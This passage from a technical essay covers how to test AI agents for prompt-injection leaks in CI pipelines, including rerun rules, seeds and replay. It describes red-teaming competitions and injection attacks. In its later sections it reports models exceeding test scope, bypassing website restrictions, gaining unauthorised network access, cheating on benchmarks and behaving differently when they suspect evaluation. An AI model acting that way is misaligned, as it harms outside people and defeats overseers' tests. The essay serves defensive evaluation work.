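The spreads are presumably standard deviations, and they are too large for a fixed success rate q. If q were fixed, the number of failures before the first success would have a mean of (1 − q)/q and a standard deviation of √(1 − q)/q, which are almost equal when q is small. For the text classifier, the spread is nearly five times the mean. Some teams succeeded almost immediately, while others needed thousands of attempts. The averages also leave out the teams that never succeeded, which makes the defences look easier to beat than they were.

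A test that records only whether an attacker succeeded can miss a regression. If an automated attacker used to need about 500 attempts to hijack an agent and now needs 90, the agent has become much less safe, but the recorded result is the same. A team should therefore also record how many attempts the first success took.

Attackers can gain far more by adapting to a particular agent than by persisting. In an existing public test, the strongest attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The first result was therefore mainly evidence that the agent could resist older attacks.

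The results of the mail challenge were more mixed. One text classifier caught 60% of the working attacks from the first phase but only 42% of those from the second, after the organisers had strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of old attacks. The detectors that read the model's internal activity caught a larger share in the second phase. Attackers seem to have become better at writing emails that look ordinary, which does not help against every defence.

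Many failed attacks can help estimate how often the same attackers would succeed. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant failed. If each attempt had had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, so the true rate for those attackers was probably lower. But Willison warns that this doesn't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts and successfully attacked all 13 frontier models at least once.

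### Frozen and freshly generated attacks

A team can run a fixed set of attacks on every commit or generate new attacks for every build. A fixed set is better for comparing commits. If the mail assistant resists 48 of 50 stored messages before an edit and 40 of the same 50 after it, the drop can't be due to harder messages.

The drawback is that a developer who keeps adjusting the prompt until all 50 messages fail may have taught the assistant to recognise only those 50. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and the mail challenge supports this warning. In existing tests, attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the challenge, 32% succeeded. The success rate against GPT-5 rose from at most 0.2% on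 earlier agent tests to 22.8%.

The way a team collects its frozen set can also bias the comparison. Suppose a team tries 1,000 messages on the mail assistant, each with a 2% chance of success, and stores the 20 or so that work. When it runs those 20 again, there is a two-in-three chance that none will work, even if nobody has changed the assistant. If the team had edited the prompt in between, it would probably credit the edit. It can avoid this mistake by rerunning the chosen messages on the old version and using the new results as the baseline.

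When attackers write their messages for one model, that model will usually do worse on the resulting test set than a model they never targeted. Anthropic therefore reports results on Gray Swan's set only for models that were not targets in the competitions. If a team's frozen set comes from attacks on last month's agent, this month's agent will probably look somewhat safer than it is.

CAISI found that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test set built from attacks on a weak model may therefore soon stop producing failures, and then it can no longer show whether the agent is improving.

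Newly generated attacks test a wider range of cases, and a developer can't tune a prompt against messages that don't exist yet. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new messages using techniques from the challenge, without any feedback from the targets. 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. These rates are modest, but an attacker who revised the failed messages would presumably do better.

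Fresh attacks are a problem because they change the test with every build. Suppose 10% of the messages a generator writes always work on the assistant and the others never do. If each build uses 20 new messages, none will work in 12% of builds, and four or more will work in 13%. A developer could see the number of successful attacks jump from zero to four after correcting a spelling mistake. With a frozen set of messages, the number in this example would stay the same until somebody changed the agent.

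Even occasional updates to a test make old and new scores hard to compare. Gray Swan's set for the Fable 5.1 system card had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Opus 5 scored 4.8% on it at 15 attempts. The Decoder had earlier reported 2.0% for the same model and number of attempts. That figure probably came from an earlier version of the same test. If so, the apparent risk more than doubled mainly because the test changed.

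Running the fresh attacks on both the old and the new version of the agent removes most of this problem, because both receive the same messages. This doubles the number of test runs, and an attacker that adapts during the test will still write different messages for each version. For those attackers, the team can compare how many scenarios end in a successful attack within a fixed number of attempts.

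### What each set should be able to block

The strengths of the two sets suggest running both but using them for different purposes. The frozen set can run on every commit and block a merge, because a clear rise in its violation rate suggests that the change under test caused it. The team should run each attack several times, and fix the number of attempts and the judge in advance. Passing only means that the agent has not become noticeably worse against known attacks.

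The fresh set is better suited to nightly runs and pre-release checks. If one of its attacks succeeds, the team should first confirm from the outbox that the violation was real, then compare the old and new agents side by side. If the attack works much more often on the new agent, the team should block or undo the change. If it works about equally often on both, the change didn't cause the weakness, but the weakness may still be serious enough to stop the release.

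This lets a vulnerable agent stay in the main codebase overnight, but rejecting the new version doesn't protect anybody if the old one has the same weakness. The urgent step is to restrict what the deployed agent can do.

Confirmed attacks should then join the frozen set, so that a later edit can't bring the weakness back unnoticed. The team needs to rerun the current agent on the enlarged set before using that set as a gate, or the next developer's change will appear to have made the agent worse. It also helps to hide some of the new attacks from the people who write the prompt. If the violation rate falls on the attacks they have seen but not on the hidden ones, the prompt is probably overfitted to the frozen set.

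## Rerunning failed tests

When a test fails for no obvious reason, developers usually run it again, and many CI systems do this automatically. The usual rule is to run a test once, rerun it only if it fails, and let the change through if any run passes. Luo and colleagues described this in 2014 as the most common way to handle flaky tests. They reported that Google reran a failing test 10 times and labelled it flaky if any rerun passed. Chromium's CI follows a similar policy.

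### Why one pass can clear a deterministic program

The rule depends on a short argument:

1. If the change contains a fault that the test can detect, the test fails on every run.
2. The test passed on one run.
3. So the change contains no fault that the test can detect.

Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests*, state the premise that a test which has found a regression keeps failing when developers rerun it. Suppose a developer breaks the function that counts unread messages, so that it returns 4 instead of 5. It will return 4 on every run, so its test will fail every time. If the test fails and then passes, something else must have caused the failure, perhaps a slow server. This is true however many times the test failed before it passed, because a fault that always causes a failure would not allow a single pass.

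The first premise has exceptions in ordinary software. For example, a Chromium printing test failed because the product crashed intermittently. The premise is usually false for an agent, because the agent's own faults are intermittent.

A pass is therefore weak evidence that an edit is harmless. The mail assistant passes 90% of the time after the bad prompt edit and 98% of the time after a harmless one, so a pass multiplies the odds that the edit is bad by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. A violation occurs 10% of the time after the bad edit and 2% of the time after a harmless one, so it multiplies those odds by five. If one edit in ten is this bad, a violation raises the probability that the current edit is bad from 10% to 36%, and a pass on the rerun lowers it only to 34%. About 19 passes in a row would be needed to bring the probability back to 10%, but the usual rule clears the edit after one.

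### How much the rule lets through

With up to three runs, the gate blocks a change only if all three end in a violation. If the runs are independent and the violation rate is q, the probability of this is q³. At a violation rate of 10%, that is 0.1%. At 50% it is 12.5%, so an agent that leaks the document in half of its runs passes 87.5% of builds. The violation rate would have to reach 79% before the gate blocked half of the builds, or 94% with Google's ten reruns.

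t0yv0 gives the same figure for a test whose success rate falls from 90% to 50%, and adds that the test will probably start failing only after the change is in the codebase. With the leaking agent, there is only one chance in eight that the gate blocks the change responsible. Otherwise the change goes in, and a later developer gets the blame. If the violation rate is 10%, the gate blocks one build in a thousand on average. A team that runs twenty builds a day would wait about 50 days for that.

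The formula slightly underestimates how many builds the gate blocks if the violation rate varies between builds, for example with the load on the provider's servers. If the rate is zero in half of the builds and 20% in the other half, the average is still 10%, but the gate blocks 0.4% of builds instead of 0.1%, which is still very few.

The usual rule catches a scenario in which the agent fails every time. This is useful because recent benchmarks suggest that violations are often concentrated in certain scenarios. But the rule misses most violations that happen in only some runs, and these are much harder to find by hand.

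### Other ways to decide from several runs

A gate can combine runs in other ways. The table gives the probability that each rule blocks a build at three violation rates:

| Rule | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Up to three runs, pass if any run passes | 0.0008% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Three runs, majority decides | 0.1% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Three runs, block on any violation | 5.9% | 27% | 87.5% |
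| Twenty runs, block on any violation | 33% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The mail assistant's usual rate is 2%, so the first column shows false alarms, and the second shows how often each rule catches the bad edit. A single run catches it a hundred times as often as the usual rule does, so adding reruns to a working safety gate makes it much weaker.

A majority vote over three runs blocks an edit with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. Extra runs make the vote less likely to catch the bad edit, because most runs still pass. The probability falls from 2.8% with three runs to 0.9% with five.

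A majority vote makes more sense when a model judges the same transcript several times, because every verdict is about the same run, in which the agent either forwarded the document or didn't. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. Voting won't help if the judge consistently misreads the transcript.

Blocking a change on any violation in twenty runs catches 88% of edits that raise a test's violation rate from 2% to 10%, but it also blocks a third of harmless changes. With 50 such tests, it would block almost every build. The rule becomes practical for a single test when the usual violation rate is very low. At 0.1%, it would block about 2% of harmless changes and still catch 88% of edits that raise the rate to 10%.

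Developers can also undo this protection by rerunning the whole build by hand, and they will get used to doing so if the gate blocks a third of harmless changes. This applies the usual rule to builds instead of tests. A developer who tries up to three times gets the bad edit through 32% of the time, compared with 12% for one try. A team that wants a strict gate therefore has to restrict who can rerun a failed build, or combine the results of all the attempts. Planned repeats that allow a few violations can reduce false alarms, but the team has to choose the limits carefully.

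### How well reruns sort failures in ordinary software

Rerunning can also lead to the opposite mistake, because a flaky failure that repeats looks like a real fault. In *DeFlaker*, Bell, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) found that the rerun feature of Maven, a build tool for Java, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures (cited in Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024, *230,439 Test Failures Later*). Bell and colleagues' own tool recognised 95.5% by marking a newly failing test as flaky if it ran none of the changed code. This method wouldn't help the mail assistant's team, because every test of the assistant runs the edited prompt.

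Timing may explain part of Maven's poor result. Apache Maven's *New option rerunFailingTestsCount* proposed rerunning a test immediately after it failed, when an overloaded machine would probably still be overloaded. Since version 3.6.0 of its test plugin, Maven has waited until the rest of the tests have finished before rerunning failed ones.

Lam and colleagues found reruns more effective. Of their 107 flaky tests, 87.8% never failed more than five times in a row, so they recommend at most five reruns. Most of the remaining tests would have needed many more than ten reruns. Failures also tended to come in longer streaks when a test ran alone than when it ran with its whole suite. These streaks are another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from three failures in a row. Reruns also cost money. Alshammari and colleagues cite a report from Google that reruns take up 2% to 16%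 of its computing resources.

Alshammari and colleagues tested an alternative, in which developers compare a new failure with old ones they have already explained. The researchers used 80,530 flaky failures from 498 flaky tests in 22 Java projects, recorded during the 10,000 runs made for *FlakeFlagger*. To get failures with a real cause, they used a tool that puts small faults into the code, which produced about 150,000 more failures from the same tests.

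All but 123 of the flaky failures had the same error type and stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the error) as another flaky failure of the same test. But real faults often produced the same traces. When the researchers counted a failure as flaky only if it matched a flaky failure and no real one, they missed 54% of the flaky failures and mistook 5.7% of the real failures for flaky ones. Results varied a lot by project. The method mistook none of the 4,364 real failures in one project for flaky ones, but 943 of the 2,306 in another.

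A method that gives more weight to rare words in the failure log did much better. It recognised almost 99% of the flaky failures and mislabelled about 1% of the real failures as flaky. Failures of the same test could appear in both the training data and the evaluation data, so the method would probably do worse on a new test.

Neither method is likely to help with the mail test. The simpler one did badly when the only information was that a check had failed, and recognised a fifth of the most common type of flaky failure. The mail test gives the same message, that the assistant forwarded the document, whether or not the latest edit made this more likely.

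The experiment also leaves out real faults that cause only occasional failures, the kind that matters most for agents. Alshammari and colleagues reran each real failure 20 times and kept it only if the test failed every time. This was a sensible way to exclude flaky failures, but it excluded these faults too. The bad prompt edit would almost never have been kept, since the chance of 20 violations in a row at a rate of 10% is 1 in 10²⁰.

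### Retrying errors that gave no verdict

Rerunning a test is reasonable when something broke before the judge could decide whether the assistant passed. If the simulated mail server crashes before the assistant opens the inbox, the run contains no information about the assistant's behaviour, so replacing it hides nothing.

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, handles three outcomes differently, according to the institute's *Scoring Policy*. If the judge reaches a verdict on the model, the run counts. If a server or program fails, Inspect records an error and can retry the run. If a judge model answers but Inspect can't extract a verdict from its answer, Inspect marks the run as unscored, leaves it out of the average and doesn't retry it. Unreadable output from the model under test, however, normally counts as a wrong answer.

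A gate should require a minimum number of readable verdicts and block the build if too many are missing, because Inspect leaves unscored runs out of its accuracy figure. In AISI's example, four runs give one right answer, one wrong answer, one error and one unscored result, and Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the two scored runs. Calculated the same way, ten runs of the mail test with one clean result and nine unreadable verdicts would score 100%.

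Retrying errors can also hide violations if the agent's behaviour causes the errors. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain inputs, those inputs get extra attempts and a better chance of success. Suppose the mail assistant forwards the document in 10% of runs, and in half of those the large attachment crashes the simulated server. If the harness retries every crashed run until one finishes, the measured violation rate is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If every forwarded document crashed the server, the measured rate would be zero.

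The harness should therefore check what the agent did before each retry. If the transcript shows the assistant sending the document to the outsider, that is a violation, even if the server crashed a moment later. Inspect has an option to score runs that ended in an error, but when retries are on, it scores only the last attempt. It keeps the earlier errors in its log, and UK AISI advises users to check whether the results of retried runs differ noticeably from those of other runs.

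If the judge's service goes down after the assistant has finished, it is safer, and usually cheaper, to rerun only the judge on the saved transcript and final state of the outbox. Inspect's retry option can run the whole test again, including the assistant, and a clean run might then replace one in which the assistant leaked the document.

Inspect doesn't treat a model's refusal as an error by default, but users can set it to do so. If they also turn on retries, Inspect would presumably run the model again after a refusal, giving it another chance to comply.

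### Keeping every result

Reruns after a violation can still be useful if the team treats them as extra measurements. Suppose CI runs the mail test in 1,000 builds, with up to three runs per build, and 10% of runs end in a violation. CI will make about 1,110 runs, and about 111 will end in a violation, which gives the correct rate of 10%. If the team keeps only the final result of each build, it will see about one failure in 1,000 builds.

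This works because each run has the same chance of a violation, q, whatever happened before it. The expected number of runs per build is 1 + q + q², and the expected number of violations is q + q² + q³, or q times the number of runs. The usual rule doesn't distort the individual results, so a team that already has the logs can recover the true rate from them. One build's reruns are too few for this. Deciding whether a particular edit made the agent worse still takes a planned set of runs.

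A team can also keep the change blocked and rerun the failed test only to learn more about it. *add --flaky_test_attempts=3, fail the pipeline when a test is flaky*, a change to the test scripts for the build tool Bazel, allows a test up to three attempts but fails the build if the results are mixed. For the mail test, this would block the bad edit 10% of the time, as a single run does, and the developer would also see whether the violation happens every time or only sometimes.

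If a test has started to fail more often and nobody knows why, t0yv0 suggests an automatic search through the recent commits, running the test many times at each step. The search tests the middle commit, discards the half that can't contain the cause, and repeats. With 64 commits, this takes six steps, or 600 runs at 100 runs per step. t0yv0 doubts this is practical, and it would be expensive for a long agent test, but a team could reserve it for its most serious scenarios.

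### What testing tools do by default

General testing tools usually retry failed tests only if a team turns retries on, and then follow the usual rule of accepting a pass on any retry. According to Apache Maven's *Rerun Failing Tests*, a build succeeds if each failing test passes on a rerun, and Maven counts those tests as flakes. Playwright, a tool for testing websites, works the same way and labels such tests "flaky" instead of "failed", according to its *Retries* page. *Retries and flaky tests*, from the documentation for the Rust test runner nextest, calls them "ultimately successful".

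Maven keeps the failing runs in its report file, and a team can make the build fail if the number of flaky tests exceeds a set limit. The user who requested this limit, in Apache Maven's *Add failOnFlakeCount option*, complained that ordinary reruns created "no pressure to fix the flakes". The limit should be zero for safety tests.

Reruns have also hidden tests that failed every time. In Apache Maven's *rerunFailingTestsCount incorrectly marks failed parametrized test as pass*, a user describes one test that ran with two inputs. The first input passed and the second failed on every attempt, but Maven reported a single flaky test and let the build pass. A team that runs one test of this kind with 50 attack messages as inputs could miss a message that works every time. Teams can check any retry feature with a test that is certain to fail.

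Tools made for language models are more varied, and usually treat repeats as measurements:

- Inspect doesn't retry errors unless told to, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*. If a user asks for several runs of each test, it averages the scores, as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains. Users can choose another rule, such as the majority or the probability that all runs succeed. Choosing the highest score amounts to passing a test if any run passes.
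- Pydantic Evals, a Python library, runs each case once by default. With more repeats, it keeps every run and averages the results for each case, according to Pydantic's *Multi-Run Evaluation*.
- Promptfoo can repeat each test a chosen number of times. Promptfoo's *Command line* gives a default pass-rate threshold of 100%, so one failure in any repeat fails the whole evaluation.
- pytest-aitest, a plugin for testing agents, passes a repeated test only if every repeat passes. It has a separate setting for retrying failed tool calls within a run.

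If a team asks for three runs of the mail test and the agent commits a violation in one of them, Playwright could pass the test, Promptfoo could fail it, and Inspect could score it 67%. Inspect's average doesn't block anything until the team sets a threshold. Lowering Promptfoo's threshold to 95% would let through an agent that fails the same one of 50 tests every time, because it still passes 98% of them. A safety gate therefore needs a limit for each scenario as well as one for the suite.

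## Fixed seeds, temperature zero and recorded responses

Besides rerunning a test after its result varies, a team can try to prevent the variation by fixing the model's random seed, setting its temperature to zero, or recording its replies and playing them back. Any of these can make the mail test give the same result in every build. The deployed assistant will still forward the document in 2% of runs, so the team needs to know how much of its behavior the repeatable test still covers.

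### Fixed seeds

Developers of machine-learning software often fix seeds to stop tests from flaking. In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) studied 114 machine-learning projects and found 461 tests that fail without their seeds. Their tool, *XSEED*, removes the commands that set seeds from a copy of each project. It runs every test many times in both versions, then lists the tests that failed only in the copy.

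Dutta and colleagues call seeding a workaround. It leaves the test's weakness in place, makes the test more brittle, and may cause developers to miss bugs that only a different sequence of computations would trigger. For 42 of the tests, the researchers tried repairs that didn't rely on a seed, such as adjusting the algorithm's settings or the limits in the test's checks. Developers had accepted 19 of these repairs when the study appeared.

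Suppose a team pins one seed for the mail test, and the model's server gives exactly repeatable results. The bad prompt edit changes the model's input, so the test produces a new run with a 10% chance of a violation. If there is no violation, the test passes in every later build until something else changes the agent. Reruns give no new information because each one repeats the first run exactly.

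With a new seed for every build, the test would be unreliable in any one build, but the evidence would accumulate. The table gives the chance that the team has seen at least one violation after a number of builds:

| Seeds | Violation rate | After 1 build | After 20 builds | After 100 builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pinned seed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A new seed for each build | 10% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
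| Twenty pinned seeds | 10% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| One pinned seed | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A new seed for each build | 2% | 2% | 33% | 87% |
| Twenty pinned seeds | 2% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A pinned seed can also produce a convincing false alarm. Suppose a harmless prompt edit leaves an agent's violation rate at 2%. The edit can still change the run that the pinned seed produces, and the new run has a 2% chance of ending in a violation. If it does, the test will fail every time after the edit, having passed every time before it, and developers will probably blame the edit. Without a pinned seed, the next build would probably pass. Running the old and new versions with a hundred different seeds each would probably show similar violation rates.

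The developer can also make the failure disappear by moving a comma in the prompt or choosing another seed. Either change works 90% of the time after the bad edit. Changing the seed of a failing test is worse than an ordinary rerun because the test then keeps passing.

Using the same random numbers before and after an edit could reduce noise, but only until the two versions write different text. Suppose a single token decides whether the assistant forwards the document, and the edit widens that token's slice of the random range from 2% to 10%. A fixed random number changes the result only if it falls in the extra 8%, and a harmless edit that leaves the slice unchanged never changes the result. In real runs the two versions do diverge, after which the same random numbers apply to different choices and the outcome is close to a fresh draw.

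Pinned seeds work better across a whole suite. If 200 different scenarios, each with its own seed, have an average violation rate of 2%, about four will end in a violation. After an edit that raises the average to 10%, about 20 will. The count estimates the average as well as 200 unseeded runs would, provided nobody chose the seeds because they passed. The count is much less useful when an edit damages only one scenario. If only the mail test's rate rises from 2% to 10%, the expected count goes from 4 to 4.08.

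A developer can use the seed that exposed a violation to repeat the run exactly and find the step where the assistant went wrong. CI can therefore choose new seeds for each build and record them, as FLASH does for tests of machine-learning code. However, the saved seed is a poor check on the repair. Once the prompt has been edited, the same seed produces a different run, and if the edit did nothing to lower a 10% violation rate, that run would still pass 90% of the time. To check the repair, the team needs many runs with new seeds.

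### Temperature zero

At temperature zero the model always picks its top-scoring token, so repeated runs give the same output unless rounding differences on the server change the order of two nearly tied tokens. The drawback is that the assistant may run at temperature 1.0 for users, so the test can miss behavior they would see.

In the one-token example, the assistant at temperature zero forwards the document only if forwarding is the most likely choice, which it isn't at either 2% or 10%. The mail test would therefore pass before and after the bad edit, however often the team ran it.

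Testing at temperature zero can also overstate the rate of violations, because it turns a likely violation into a certain one. The measured rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate users experience.

Testing at temperature zero makes sense if the deployed agent also runs at zero. For other agents, it can be a quick first check for violations that have become the model's default behavior, which might happen if someone deleted the safety instructions from the prompt. A clean result shouldn't replace runs at the deployed temperature.

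Unlike the agent's temperature, the judge model's temperature doesn't affect users. Setting it to zero removes some, but not all, of the judge's noise without changing the agent's behavior. A judge that scores a transcript wrongly will probably make the same mistake each time.

### Servers that give repeatable output

The rounding differences can be removed without changing the temperature. A chip computes a long sum faster by splitting it into parts, adding them in parallel and combining the results. When a batch contains few requests, standard serving software may split each sum into more parts to keep the whole chip busy, which changes the rounding.

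For its Feynman test, Thinking Machines wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This required changes to normalisation (which keeps the numbers within a manageable range), matrix multiplication, and attention (in which the model relates each token to earlier ones). Rounding errors still occur, but they are the same every time.

Repeatable software is slower because a fixed split can leave part of the chip idle. In Thinking Machines' trial with a small model, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds with a repeatable version that had faster attention. A run that takes 60% longer is probably acceptable for a CI suite, but a provider that serves millions of users has more reason to refuse the slowdown.

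With such a server, a fixed seed makes the output repeatable at any temperature. A team that runs an open-weight model itself can therefore test at the temperature its users get and still repeat any failing run. To do so, it must also keep the chips, the serving software and the tools' responses the same, because the seed doesn't control them.

Teams that use a hosted model are limited to the settings the provider offers. OpenAI added a seed setting to its API in 2023 but promised only a best effort at repeatable output. Each response included a fingerprint of the system's configuration, so customers could see when a change might affect their results. Teams can't run Claude 4.7 and later models at temperature zero. The saved transcript may be the only exact record of a hosted model's violation, so CI should keep it.

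### Recorded model replies

In a replay, the harness answers each request to the model with a stored reply from an earlier run. The model isn't running, so a replay uses little compute and is exactly repeatable if the rest of the software is deterministic.

Reusing recorded runs can save a lot of money. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run of a frontier agent costs $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Four of the six kinds of test in *AgentAssay* can use recorded runs without calling a model again, including checks of which tools and decision paths the runs covered and whether the agent followed a written set of rules.

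Replay is the best way to test the code around the model. Suppose the mail assistant's team adds a rule that blocks any private attachment to an unknown address until the user approves it. The assistant tries to forward the document only once in 50 live runs, so most of them would never trigger the rule. With a recording of one violation, the team can replay the same attempt in every build, and the rule should block it every time. The team can also edit the recording to put the outsider's address in the blind-copy field, or to send a link instead of an attachment.

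The old assumption about regression tests holds here, because the model's output no longer varies. If the rule blocks the recorded message in one run and lets it through in the next, the code has a bug, perhaps a timing fault in the permission check. The same applies to the parser, which turns the model's text into tool commands. A team can save malformed replies and check that the parser doesn't turn any of them into a command to send mail.

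A replay can't show how the model responds to a new prompt, because the stored replies answer the old one. Replay software that requires an exact match stops with an error when the prompt changes, which is inconvenient but doesn't hide the mismatch. Software that accepts an approximate match returns the old reply, so if the recorded run had no violation, the bad prompt edit passes every time. Developers may make a new recording whenever the prompt changes, but that tests the new prompt with only a single live run. If they keep recording until the test passes, they are using another version of the usual rerun rule.

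The same limit applies to Bhardwaj's offline tests. They save 100% of the cost by never running the agent, so they can find violations in old transcripts but can't tell whether today's edit made violations more common. They also can't detect changes by the provider. A change to the surrounding code can also make a recording out of date. If the assistant's search tool starts to return five messages instead of ten, the stored replies after that step come from a conversation that would no longer happen.

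### Recorded and simulated tools with a live model

A team can keep the model live and simulate only its tools, as the mail test already does with its server, inbox and outbox. This removes slow networks and changing webpages as causes of failure. The model can still behave differently each time, so the mail test fails in about 2% of runs, as it should.

Recorded tools are harder to combine with a live model than simulated ones, because the recording contains only the calls from one earlier run. The next run may search for different words or open the messages in another order. Most seriously, a recording of a clean run has no response for the command to forward the document. If the agent tries to forward it, the harness may return an error and leave the outbox empty, so a judge that checks only the outbox will miss the violation. The judge should count the attempt itself as a violation, even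 if nothing was sent.

A simulated server can respond to any sequence of commands and keep track of what has changed, so the agent can take more routes. But it takes more work to build, and it can behave differently from the real server. If it rejects all mail with large attachments and the real server doesn't, the test will underestimate the violation rate. Occasionally running the same commands on the simulated server and on a real test account, with no model involved, would reveal such differences.

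### The risk of live environments

Real tools would make the test more realistic, but a test designed to provoke harm would then sometimes cause real harm. If the mail test used a real mail server and a real private document, a team with twenty builds a day and a violation rate of 2% would leak the document about once every two and a half days.

AI developers and evaluators ran into this problem repeatedly in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

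AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

Less dramatic tests can cause problems too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

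Telling the model that it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

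These were mostly cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so the rates are weak evidence about a mail assistant. But any team could make the same configuration mistake. The harness should block outside connections at the network level and confirm before each run that it can't reach an outside address. The test should use invented documents and passwords, so that a leak would do no harm if the block failed.

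### Models that suspect a test

A different weakness of simulated tools is that the model may notice they are simulated. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often write that they are being tested and guess at the test's purpose, and occasionally behave differently as a result. The test's violation rate can then differ from the rate in real use.

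Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. The measured violation rate is then

measured rate = s × q(suspecting) + (1 − s) × q(not suspecting)

Suppose the mail assistant suspects a test in 80% of test runs and never forwards the document in those runs, but suspects nothing in real use. A real violation rate of 2% would then appear as 0.4%, and the 10% rate after the bad edit as 2%. The edited assistant would look as safe as the team had believed the old one to be. A new model that recognised tests more often would also seem safer, even if it behaved the same in real use.

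Some evidence supports such an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, then told them in one added line that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a few days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't built as a trap, so good results in an obvious trap may not carry over to ordinary work.

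Hsu and Arnesen, of OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction when they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks. All six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, positive if the stated purpose was correct and negative if it was wrong. The gaps were largest for the models that most often named a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

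These findings may be compatible. The line peralice added also said what the benchmark measured, so it came close to stating the purpose. A model that thinks the mail test measures how safely it behaves may be more careful than usual. If it thinks the test measures how fully it follows instructions, it may forward the document because a message told it to.

Little is known about how much evaluation awareness changes the behaviour of the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a sense of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

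A team has good reason not to dismiss a violation just because the transcript shows that the model thought nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, on grounds that didn't hold up, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the mail assistant forwards the document because it has concluded on weak grounds that the inbox is fake, it could draw the same conclusion about a real one.

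The team can make the simulated inbox less conspicuous with plausible names, ordinary dates and plenty of dull mail. Tool responses recorded from real accounts, with private details replaced, would probably look more natural than invented ones. It also helps to report, next to the violation rate, the share of transcripts in which the agent mentions a test. If the violation rate falls while this share rises, the agent hasn't necessarily become safer. The share is a minimum estimate of how often the agent suspects a test, because it can do so without writing it down. The estimate may also become less reliable with newer models, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

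The most direct check is to compare the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed evaluations. The mail assistant's blocking rule can block and record every attempt to send a private document to an unknown address. Real attacks may be too rare, or too different from the one in the test, to give a comparable rate. But if the assistant falls for real messages much like those it resists in CI, the team has good reason to distrust the test.

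## Quarantining or ignoring flaky tests

A team that can't make a flaky test reliable can quarantine it, which means either running it without letting its result block changes or not running it at all. If the mail assistant's team quarantined the mail test, it would no longer block harmless changes, but the bad prompt edit would go through every time.

### How teams quarantine tests

In *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests*, Fowler (2011) advised teams to move flaky tests into a separate suite so that developers could keep trusting the healthy ones. He meant this to be temporary and warned that teams forget the tests they put there. Some teams therefore set a limit, such as eight quarantined tests at a time or one week per test. The team behind the product Mingle kept its quarantined tests in the release pipeline, one stage after the healthy ones, so it had to fix them quickly. Fowler advised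 most teams against this because slow repairs would leave the build broken for too long.

Large companies automate quarantining. Micco describes a Google tool that monitors how flaky each test is. If a test becomes too flaky, the tool quarantines it and files a bug report so that developers can fix it. Micco acknowledges that this could easily hide a real bug, such as a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

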